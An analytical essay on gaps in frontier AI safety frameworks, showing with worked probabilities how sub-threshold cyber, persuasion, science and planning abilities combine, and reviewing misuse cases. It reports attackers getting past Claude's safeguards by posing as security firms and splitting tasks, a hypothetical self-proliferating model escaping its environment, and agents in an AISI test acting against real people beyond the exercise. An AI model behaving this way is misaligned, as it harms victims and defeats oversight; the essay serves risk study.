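# When AI capabilities below every separate danger threshold combine into a serious risk

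## How do developers decide that a model is not dangerous, and where is the gap?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test each new model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Since 2023, many of them have published their rules for judging the results, under names such as "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, counted twelve such documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

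Under these rules, a developer assesses each kind of danger separately. It examines how well the model can help with cyber attacks, help with weapons, and manipulate people, and compares each result with a threshold set in advance. If the model stays below every threshold, the developer concludes that it needs no special protection. That conclusion can be wrong because several abilities, each below its own threshold, may together let an attacker carry out a plan that none of them would make possible alone. A developer who compares the results one at a time may never notice this.

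### The basic terms

A *domain* is a kind of harm that a developer assesses separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, surveyed its members' policies in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) and found agreement forming around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyber attack; and advanced autonomous behaviour, meaning AI systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves faster than anyone can govern them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has four: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a joint domain for machine learning research and misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend). Developers partly choose where to draw the borders between domains. Misalignment was still an exploratory addition in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety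 Framework Report* (2025), and Google merged it with machine learning research in version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. That version was still the newest in late September, according to Luis Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

Within a domain, developers write *threat scenarios*, which describe a path from an actor's intention to a harm and the steps and abilities it requires. In one example, a person of moderate skill wants to produce a known chemical weapon. Scenarios usually break down into stages. For a biological attack, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An actor who can manage four of those stages but not the fifth has a *bottleneck* there and gains little from help with the other four.

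*Uplift* is how much a model raises an actor's chance of success over what the actor could do without it. If a group has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack unaided and a 2 per cent chance with the model, the uplift is a factor of 2. The figure depends on what counts as "unaided". Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, while Microsoft and Amazon, according to a Frontier Model Forum survey, compare theirs with the tools already available. The second baseline changes as new tools are released, and the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many models each add an increase too small to cross a threshold but may together add a large one. Risk creep builds up across models, whereas this section is about a gap within a single model.

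A *capability threshold* is a predefined level of ability at which a developer treats a model as needing extra safeguards. Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. It sets them by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to cause that harm. The table paraphrases the five levels. The security numbers follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's weights (its learned numbers) against theft.

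| Domain | Critical level in Google's framework | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
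| Machine learning research: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Machine learning research: automation | Ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | 4 |

Google also has two kinds of lower marker. *Tracked* levels, which exist so far for CBRN and misalignment, cover risks of significant but not severe harm. *Alert thresholds* are slightly below the critical levels, and reaching one prompts a closer look. For example, according to the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces, the cyber ability of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model of early 2026, had grown since the previous model and had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

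*Safeguards* are the protections a developer adds once a model reaches a danger threshold. Some protect the weights, such as access controls and background checks on staff. Others limit what users can get out of the model, such as training it to refuse, monitoring conversations and verifying users' identities. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with uplift trials, expert probing and tests of virology knowledge. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant biological threshold, so it released the model under the stricter of two sets of safeguards, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025).

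### The per-domain rule

The *per-domain rule* puts these parts together. The developer flags a model if it reaches the threshold in at least one domain, and clears it otherwise. Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the model's abilities in n domains and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the thresholds. The developer

- clears the model if cᵢ < tᵢ for every i from 1 to n;
- flags the model if cᵢ ≥ tᵢ for at least one i.

The full list (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) is the model's *capability profile*, and an ability below its danger threshold is *sub-threshold*. In practice, developers can only estimate these values. Google draws on automated tests, expert judgement and outside evidence, and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

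With two domains, the rule can be drawn as a graph, with cyber ability on the horizontal axis and manipulation on the vertical one. The thresholds are a vertical line at t₁ and a horizontal line at t₂, and every profile in the rectangle between these lines and the axes counts as safe. With three domains the rectangle becomes a box, and with more, a higher-dimensional box.

Suppose model A reaches 90 per cent of the cyber threshold and has almost no ability to manipulate anyone, model B reaches 90 per cent of both the cyber and manipulation thresholds, and model C exceeds the cyber threshold by 5 per cent but cannot manipulate at all. Under the per-domain rule, the developer clears A and B and flags C, because the cyber threshold is t₁ whatever the model can do in other domains. Whether B is more dangerous than C depends on whether cyber ability and manipulation help each other in some attack,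 which the rule does not take into account.

### The step from "no single ability" to "not together"

Under section 1.3.5 of its framework, Google will treat a model that reaches none of the critical or tracked levels as posing an "acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". Google reasons that such a model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to scenarios of significant or severe harm.

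Each test supports a claim about one domain, that a particular ability falls below its danger threshold. Google's reason for deciding that the model is not dangerous is a claim about the whole model. It assumes that abilities that fall short separately also fall short in combination, which does not follow from the tests. For example, neither key to a bank deposit box with two locks opens it alone, but a person with both keys can open it.

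If more ability in any domain never makes a model less dangerous, then the most dangerous models below every threshold are those near the corner (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), just short of all the thresholds at once. The per-domain rule is safe if and only if such a model would pose an acceptable risk. It fails if even one path to severe harm requires only below-threshold abilities in different domains. A developer who sets the cyber threshold t₁ by studying cyber scenarios makes some assumption, often unstated, about the model's other abilities. If the developer assumed those abilities were negligible, the developer has not assessed the risk of a model near every threshold at once.

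Google could answer that its definitions already cover this. The critical levels are based on the minimal *set* of capabilities needed for a path, and that set may contain several. The misuse levels also refer to harm as the outcome, so a full trial of a CBRN scenario would pick up any persuasive or technical help the model gave. And Google says that its risk assessment will necessarily look at cross-cutting abilities such as reasoning, tool use and agency (acting on its own over many steps). This is a good answer for paths that stay within a domain.

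This reasoning is weaker for paths to harm that cross from one domain into another. Google sets its capability levels and assesses its models domain by domain. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate threat models, assessments and conclusions for CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An analyst working on the cyber chapter may well consider manipulation, since attackers have long broken into networks by deceiving employees, but Google's criterion for accepting a model's risk does not require this. The alert thresholds help a little because they bring in experts before a model reaches a capability level. But they also apply to one domain at a time, so a model could stay below all of them and still have capabilities that combine into a serious risk.

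The problem remains after a model crosses one threshold. Google's newest model may have done so. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. Google describes its mitigations as limited to what the specific level requires. So if a model reaches the cyber level, Google adds safeguards against cyber misuse, and the model's sub-threshold abilities in other domains stay as they were.

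### Why developers limit abilities and not risk

Developers could instead limit harm directly by setting a *risk threshold*, which caps the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from older industries. American aviation guidance holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold, by contrast, might be the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, an example from the Frontier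 Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A model's capabilities are only a proxy for its risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues accept this but still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to base decisions on. There are few past incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might attack. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a motive to produce low estimates. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are more closely tied to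 risk than training compute is and easier to measure than risk itself.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a *risk model*, an explicit account of how a model's abilities lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. A complete risk model would account for combinations, because it would include paths to harm that draw on two domains.

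They do not expect anyone to map every path, which is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, and they suggest that companies begin with a small number of key scenarios. A path that crosses domains affects neither domain's threshold if nobody has written it down. In 2024, however, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to focus more on whether an ability *could* cause large-scale harm than on how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than they need to be. This might leave room for combinations, but nobody designed the margin for that purpose, so there is no reason to expect it to be the right size.

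Risk thresholds also have the advantage of a common unit, so expected deaths from a cyber attack can be added to expected deaths from a pathogen. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (flying debris, toxic release and blast), and later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is nearly the same total. Scores on a hacking test and a persuasion test can't be added in this way. However, the total risk estimate will be too low if it covers cyber attacks, pathogens and manipulation campaigns but omits an attack that needs two of these abilities at once.

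### Judging the whole profile

The idea that combinations matter is older than most of the frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. It appeared a year before Google published its first framework, and ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The paper defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition and long-horizon planning, and predicted that the "most risky scenarios will involve multiple dangerous capabilities combined together".

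Their own list supports this. Under "self-proliferation" they describe a model that escapes its environment by exploiting a software flaw or getting an engineer to help, earns money, rents computers and runs many other AI systems. These actions draw on at least cyber-offence, persuasion and planning, which the list also includes as separate entries.

They also proposed a different test, under which a developer treats a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses the model or that the model itself is misaligned. Let D be the set of all such profiles. The developer flags the model if its profile lies in D. The per-domain rule amounts to guessing that D is everything outside the box.

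What belongs in D depends on the user as well as the model. Shevlane and colleagues point out that the user can sometimes supply a missing ability, or buy it from hired workers or other AI systems. A trained chemist, for example, may need the model only for planning and deception. A profile that is useless to one user can therefore be sufficient for another, so any list of dangerous combinations has to state what skills and resources it assumes the user has.

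They did not attempt such a list. They left the question of which combinations would be most dangerous to further research, and they set no levels for the abilities involved. A developer could accept their heuristic in full and still have nothing to compare a model's profile with.

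## How can abilities that are each too weak add up to a danger?

The danger added by a combination of abilities depends on how the steps of an operation fit together. A made-up operation with round numbers shows how modest abilities can add up to a large danger, and when they don't.

### Three steps that must all succeed

To carry out the operation, the actor needs cyber ability to get into a computer system, persuasion to win another person's cooperation, and scientific ability to complete a piece of technical work. Without AI, the actor has a 0.1 chance of succeeding at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

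Now suppose a model doubles the actor's chance of success at each step, to 0.2. The whole operation's chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The uplift is twofold at each step and eightfold for the operation.

Suppose also that the developer has set the threshold in every domain at an uplift of 3. Testers measure an uplift of 2 in each of cyber, persuasion and science, so the developer clears the model under the per-domain rule. A developer who worries about an uplift of 3 would presumably also worry about the combined uplift of 8, which nobody has measured.

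The cyber testers could ask volunteers to attempt the whole operation instead of the first step alone, but this more realistic test does not necessarily reveal the full uplift. If the volunteers may use the model only to get into the system, their chance of finishing rises from 0.001 to 0.002, which is again an uplift of 2. The testers measure an uplift of 8 only if the volunteers may use the model for every step. Two developers with the same written threshold could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they gave their volunteers different instructions.

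The general result is short. Write pᵢ for the actor's unaided chance at step i and uᵢ for the model's uplift there. Then

total uplift = (u₁p₁ × u₂p₂ × … × uₙpₙ) ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ.

If the threshold is an uplift of T in each of n domains, a model can stay below it in every domain and still have a total uplift just under Tⁿ. With a threshold of 3 in three domains, a model with an uplift of 2.9 in each would pass every test and multiply the actor's chance of success by about 24. The only other limit is that no chance can exceed 1. An operation that the actor would manage half the time without help can have a total uplift of at most 2, so large multiples are possible only for operations that are unlikely to succeed without help.

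The exponent n counts the parts that the developer tests separately, which may be fewer than the steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models some cyber attacks as a chain of phases that must all succeed, and its main indicator of ability is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model that is weak at any necessary phase fails to finish, so a test like this already includes the multiplication between cyber phases. But it covers only the cyber domain, so a persuasion or science step outside the simulation doesn't affect the score.

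How much a 0.008 chance of success matters depends on how often people try. If a hundred groups attempted the operation every year, the expected number of successes would rise from one a decade to eight. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, and a model can raise all three. If the model in the example also doubled the number of attempts, perhaps by making each one cheaper, expected harm would be 16 times as high.

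Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply a similar calculation to real threat scenarios. They break a scenario into steps and estimate the chance that each step succeeds without AI. They then ask experts how that chance would change if the actor had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty, and combine the answers by simulation. They claim that this kind of risk modeling can reveal interactions between capabilities. A capability may pose too little risk to cause concern by itself but enough when considered together with another. They give no worked example of this, but the three-step operation is one way it could happen.

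### When one step changes the next

The example assumed that the steps don't affect one another, which is rarely true of real operations. Multiplication survives without this assumption, provided that each number is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*:

chance of the whole = P(access) × P(cooperation, given access) × P(technical work, given access and cooperation).

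Anterola and colleagues point out that this is the chain rule of probability. A developer who tests persuasion by itself does not measure the second term, because someone who has already got into the system may know much more about whom to approach and what to say.

This could make the true uplift larger or smaller than the product of the separate results. Suppose that getting in yields more material than an unaided actor can read in time, so the chance of winning cooperation stays at 0.1. A model that can process the material might raise that chance to 0.5. The uplift at that step would be 5, although the persuasion testers found an uplift of 2 with volunteers who had no such material. The total uplift would then be 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. If instead the material is so helpful that the unaided actor's chance rises to 0.8 once inside, the model can raise it further by a factor of at most 1.25, and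 the total uplift is at most 2 × 1.25 × 2 = 5.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the first of these possibilities in general terms. They write that scientific reasoning, technical execution, communication, planning and coordination "may reinforce one another", and that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and gives no measurements to support this claim.

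They also warn against multiplying the factors by default, because a product is zero whenever one factor is zero. They argue that anyone who uses such a formula must justify it for the particular path to harm. For example, a model with no direct access to tools can still have an effect through people who act on its output, so "no tool access" should not automatically make the whole risk zero. As an alternative, they sketch a smooth curve in which each factor adds to a sum, pairs of factors can add something extra, and an S-shaped function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They attach no measured values to the curve.

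Even without the extra terms for pairs, a curve like this reproduces the effect in the three-step example, because each fixed addition to the sum multiplies the *odds* of success by a fixed amount. If the unaided chance is 0.001 and three abilities each double the odds, the chance rises to about 0.0079, an uplift of almost 8. If the unaided chance is 0.5, the same three doublings raise it to 0.89, an uplift of less than 2. As long as success is unlikely, adding to the sum almost multiplies the chance of success, so the effect does not require the operation to be a strict chain.

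Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of current practice in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They argue that methods which examine capabilities in isolation miss the interactions between them, and that this can make risk estimates too low or too high. Developers tend to take in only the point about underestimates, but overestimates also matter for a joint criterion, because some combinations are less dangerous than the separate results suggest.

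### Separate routes to the same harm

Some abilities are alternatives to each other. Suppose the actor can reach the same goal in three independent ways, by cyber means, persuasion or technical work, and needs only one to succeed. Each has a 0.1 chance of success without AI and a 0.2 chance with the model, an uplift of 2. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all fail, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271 without AI and 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488 with the model. The total uplift is 1.8, slightly less than the uplift on each route, because an actor who succeeds in two ways gains nothing from the second.

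When any one route is enough and the routes are independent, the total uplift cannot exceed the largest uplift on a single route. A developer who keeps the uplift on each route below 3 therefore keeps the total below 3, so the per-domain rule works in this case.

The per-domain rule works less well if the developer limits the *added* chance of harm instead of the multiple. The model in this example adds 0.1 to the chance on each route and 0.217 to the total. For rare harms, the overlap is negligible, so the additions sum and a limit of D on each of n routes allows a total of almost n × D. Anterola and colleagues add up the extra harm across all paths in this way. The excess the rule can allow therefore grows in proportion to the number of domains when the routes are separate, and exponentially when all the steps are necessary.

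Murray and colleagues also describe a case where choosing one route rules out the others, for instance because a failed attempt would expose the actor. The actor's chance of success is then only that of the chosen route. In the example, that is 0.2 with the model instead of 0.1 without it, whichever route the actor picks, and the combination adds nothing.

Most real operations mix these structures. In Anterola and colleagues' cyber model, an attacker can get in by either deceiving a person or exploiting a software flaw, and must then complete the remaining phases in sequence. Persuasion and cyber ability are therefore alternatives at the first step, but the chances of success at each step still multiply. Suppose the access step in the three-step example had two such alternatives, each with a 0.1 chance of success unaided and 0.2 with the model. The chance of getting in would be 0.19 without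 the model and 0.36 with it. The chance of completing the whole operation would rise from 0.0019 to 0.0144, an uplift of about 7.6. An assessor who decided not to assess persuasion and cyber ability together because they are substitutes at the first step would miss most of the danger.

### A step that nobody can do

A bottleneck can make gains on other steps useless. If the actor has no chance of completing the technical work and the model doesn't help with it, the operation fails every time, even if the model doubles or triples the chances of access and cooperation. An assessor who adds up the model's contributions would overstate the risk, which is one way to get the overestimate that Jackson and colleagues mention.

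The help with the other steps has no effect yet, but it can add to the risk later. Suppose that a later model, or a change in the world, gives the actor a 0.1 chance of succeeding at the technical work. If nothing had improved at the other two steps, the operation would now have a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 chance of success. If the earlier model had already doubled the chance of success at both, the operation's chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. The risk rises four times as much because of abilities that the developer had correctly judged, perhaps several versions ago, to make no difference at the time.

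A threshold defined as a multiple does not work at such a step, because any improvement on zero is an infinite multiple. Developers can avoid this by defining the threshold as the removal of the bottleneck. One of OpenAI's cyber thresholds, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A threshold like this works as long as the bottleneck lies in the domain the testers are examining. If the bottleneck is a persuasion step between cyber steps, the cyber testers have to know that.

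Few steps are strictly impossible in practice, so it is often more useful to ask which step is least likely to succeed. Suppose the actor succeeds 90 per cent of the time at gaining access, 90 per cent at securing cooperation and 1 per cent at the technical work. Perfect help with the first two steps raises the total chance by a factor of only 1.23 (1 ÷ 0.81), and any further increase must come from help with the technical work. The per-domain rule is a reasonable approximation for an operation like this, but a poor one when the difficulty is spread evenly over several domains, as in the original example.

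### One skill behind every step

The most serious objection to the uplift of 8 is that the three chances of success may not be independent. Suppose that ten of a hundred actors are exceptionally competent and complete every step, while the other ninety complete none. The success rate at each step is 0.1, and the chance of completing the whole operation is also 0.1, because the same ten people succeed throughout. If the model makes ten more people competent, both rates rise to 0.2. The total uplift is then 2, the same as at each step, so the per-domain rule does not understate it.

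Even a small dependence between the steps can greatly reduce the uplift. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten a single underlying skill decides all three steps together, and that in the other nine the steps are independent. The success rate at each step is still 0.1 without the model and 0.2 with it, so the separate tests give the same results as before. But the whole operation now succeeds with a chance of 0.0109 without the model and 0.0272 with it, so the uplift falls from 8 to 2.5, below the threshold of 3. If the shared skill decides one attempt in a hundred, the uplift is about 5.

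However, the risk can be high even when the uplift is small. When one skill decides everything, the actor's chance of success with the model is 0.2 instead of 0.008. The total uplift is smaller because the operation was already far more likely to succeed than the separate tests suggested. This would reassure a developer who limits uplift, but not one who limits the probability of harm.

Murray and colleagues propose to deal with this by adding the actor's skill to the risk model as a separate factor that influences several steps. They also fix the type of actor in advance, for example a hobbyist or a state agency, and estimate all the chances for that type. Fixing the type removes much of the correlation in the example, which came from mixing ten experts with ninety beginners. Among beginners alone, the successes are much less likely to come from the same few people. Some correlation will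 remain, because beginners also differ from each other.

A second kind of correlation works in the opposite direction. Jackson and colleagues observe that a *model's* abilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for helping that software avoid detection. Most current risk models still assume independence, which they consider rarely justified.

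Suppose a developer is unsure how much a new model helps with each of three steps. The uplift at each step is either 1 (no help) or 3, with equal probability, so the average is 2. If the three uplifts are independent, the expected total is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If they are always equal, the total is 27 half the time and 1 the other half, so the expected total is 14. Correlation between the steps of an attempt reduces the total uplift, but correlation between a model's abilities raises the expected total and makes the extreme case more likely. Correlated abilities also mean that models close to several thresholds at once are probably common. A new model is therefore more likely to resemble model B from the last section, at 90 per cent of both thresholds, than a developer would guess by treating the domains as unrelated.

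Nobody has an easy way to measure either effect. The number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors have ten pairs, and ten factors have forty-five. Jackson and colleagues caution that modelling these dependencies explicitly may introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling them. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the correlation between phases. For now, the uplift of 8 is best read as what the separate tests imply if nothing else connects the steps. The true figure could be higher or lower.

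### What the actor can already do

The model doesn't help with a step that the actor could complete anyway. A trained scientist may gain nothing from its scientific advice, and someone with a willing accomplice doesn't need its persuasive skills. The table shows the three-step operation for actors who are already certain to complete some of the steps, while the model doubles their chance of success at the rest.

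| Steps the actor can already do | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.007 |
| One | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The per-domain rule has a gap only for actors who lack at least two of the abilities. Someone who lacks only one gets an uplift of 2, the same as measured in that domain's tests. But this person gains the most in absolute terms, because their chance rises by 0.1, compared with 0.007 for the complete beginner.

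Which group matters more depends on how many people are in each. If there are a thousand beginners for every ten people who lack only one ability, and each person makes one attempt, the model produces about seven extra successes among the beginners and one among the others. Anterola and colleagues assume a similar imbalance for cybercrime. They allocate 80 million attempts a year to one of the least skilled types of attack and 2 million to one at the next level up, but describe these figures as illustrative.

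Murray and colleagues use the same fact to save effort. In their cyber models, they do not ask experts to estimate the uplift at any step where the unaided chance of success is already above 85 per cent, because the uplift there can't exceed a factor of about 1.18. This is sensible for one type of actor, but an assessor would have to check again for a less capable type, who may find the same step hard.

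An actor can also hire people or use other AI models, so the total uplift depends on which abilities the actor still lacks with that help.

The effect of a large uplift on total harm depends on how much harm the affected operations would cause without AI. Suppose that operations like the one in the example account for 1 per cent of the harm that actors would cause without AI, and that the model affects nothing else. An uplift of 8 then raises total harm by 7 per cent. One could reasonably conclude that developers should concentrate on the common, single-domain attacks that make up the other 99 per cent. Murray and colleagues take a similar position. They admit that their method of choosing scenarios favours historically common ones, but defend it for a twelve-month horizon, arguing that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the total.

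This argument is weak because nobody knows the true value of the 1 per cent figure. Operations that succeed once in a thousand attempts leave almost no record, and combined uplift can be largest for these operations. A rare operation can also account for most of the total harm if a single success is extremely harmful. The argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary fraud than for the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

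### Planning and long unattended work

To combine the three steps, somebody has to decide on their order, carry what they learn in one step over to the next, notice when something has gone wrong, and change the plan. In Shevlane and colleagues' list, the entry for long-horizon planning includes planning "within and across many domains" and adapting to unexpected obstacles. A related ability is *sustained autonomous work*, which lets a model carry on through many actions without a person directing each one.

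Planning can be added to the example as two more probabilities, one for each transition between steps. Suppose the unaided actor has a 0.5 chance of making each transition, and the model raises this to 0.8. The operation's chance of success is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025 without the model and 0.008 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00512 with it, a total uplift of about 20. Planning contributes a factor of 2.56, which no cyber, persuasion or science test would measure.

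Sustained work can also allow repeated attempts. Suppose the unaided actor has time to try each step once, while the model works quickly enough to try each step twice. If the tries are independent, two tries at 0.2 give a chance of 0.36, so the operation's chance of success is 0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.047, and the uplift is about 47. A test that gives volunteers only one try would still measure an uplift of 2 at each step.

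The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it overstates how much retries help when a failure makes the next attempt harder, as it may by alerting the target. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study that applies Murray and colleagues' method to cyber attacks, treats every step as either a success or a failure. It acknowledges that this leaves out partial results, which can make it harder to evade defences later. Retries help most in work that the target can't observe, such as the technical step in the example.

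Anterola and colleagues collect results that illustrate how finishing a long task differs from being good at its parts. On the simulated 32-step attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both completed 22 steps on average, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten runs. The difference between the first two may be partly luck, since Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Still, a developer who looked only at the average number of steps would have rated the two models equal. Performance also improved by as much as 59 per cent when the models could process ten times as much text, with no sign of levelling off, so a model's ability to finish depends on how long somebody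 lets it work.

Risk modellers have begun to recognise this kind of help. Jackson and colleagues list coordinating separate stages as one way AI makes cyber attacks more effective, alongside improving individual steps and speeding them up. The companion study also discusses help with strategy and planning as a source of uplift. Both consider such help only in cyber attacks, where the stages all belong to one domain.

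Developers who test for advanced autonomous behaviour look for systems that act against human intentions or improve themselves too quickly. A model that follows a criminal's instructions through a long operation does neither. Its planning ability could be well short of the level that matters for loss of control and still be enough to connect three steps that the criminal could not have connected alone. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a model's permission to act is separate from its reliability, since a developer can let a model act freely although it performs badly on long tasks, or closely supervise a very capable one. An assessor who wants to know whether a model's planning can connect its other abilities therefore has to look at both the model and the system around it, including the tools it can use, what it can remember between sessions and how often a person must approve its actions.

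## What evidence is there that combinations matter in practice?

The arithmetic shows that modest abilities could add up to a serious danger, but the evidence that they do so with real models and real people is thin. It consists of a few cases of misuse, an accident during government testing, one large laboratory trial, and some tests of what models can do. Three criteria help to judge how much each piece supports the worry.

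- *Domain test.* Did the harm, or the attempt, draw on abilities from more than one domain? If it needed only cyber ability, a well-placed cyber threshold would have been enough.
- *Threshold test.* Was the model below every capability threshold in force at the time? If it had already reached one, the per-domain rule would have flagged it.
- *Severity test.* Was the harm as bad as the ones developers set thresholds to prevent? Shevlane and colleagues' definition of extreme risks is a reasonable yardstick.

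Only a case that passes all three would show directly that the per-domain rule fails to prevent a disaster, but a case that passes one or two can still show how well current models combine different skills.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool that lets a model write and run programs, to steal data from organisations and demand money for keeping it private. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, health-care providers and emergency services.

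The model helped at almost every stage. It looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and got into networks. It then sorted the stolen files, used the financial records to work out how much to ask for, and wrote demands that cited the victim's figures and the regulations for its industry. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally higher.

As in the made-up three-step operation, getting in made the next step easier. The letters were so specific only because the theft had succeeded.

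It is less clear how much the combination mattered. A ransom letter works mainly by threat, and criminals wrote such letters long before AI, so the intrusion may have been the difficult part. Anthropic believes AI let one operator have the impact of a whole team, but this is an investigator's judgement. Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, and nobody can observe what the same person would have achieved without a model.

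It is also unclear whether the model was below all of Anthropic's thresholds, because the company does not state which model the criminal used or how it compared with them. If the criminal used Claude Opus 4, the per-domain rule had already flagged the model, but for a biological danger unrelated to extortion.

The campaign clearly fails the severity test. If all 17 organisations had received a demand for $500,000, the total would be $8.5 million, less than one ten-thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars in Shevlane and colleagues' definition. Ransom demands don't include recovery costs or the harm to people whose medical records the criminal stole, but these are unlikely to close a gap that large.

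Three months later Anthropic disclosed that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important decisions, such as when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one sequence the model worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

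The share of the work the model did doesn't show how much it helped the group. A well-resourced state group could presumably have broken into some of these targets unaided, so the model may have done little to improve its chances against any single target. It probably had a larger effect on the number of attempts. If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. The actual gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check the model's findings, which were often overstated and sometimes invented. For instance, some of the credentials it reported obtaining didn't work.

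The campaign mostly fails the domain test, since breaking into networks, collecting credentials and searching databases all belong to cyber. The only persuasion Anthropic describes was aimed at the model itself. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. This resembles a combination of sub-threshold abilities, because acceptable parts added up to a harmful whole, but the parts were requests rather than abilities. A developer deals with that by monitoring what users do over time, and a joint criterion for abilities would not help.

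Anthropic does not state the thresholds that applied to this model either. It says its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but does not say how close they were to a threshold. It also does not estimate the damage. Stolen secrets are hard to price, but nothing in the disclosure suggests harm on the scale of the yardstick. Anthropic published a newer collection of cases, *Countering misuse of AI*, in September 2026.

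### Agents that put pressure on a software maintainer

The clearest example of models mixing technical and social action was an accident. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure cyber ability. It ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026), in 10 of the runs an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

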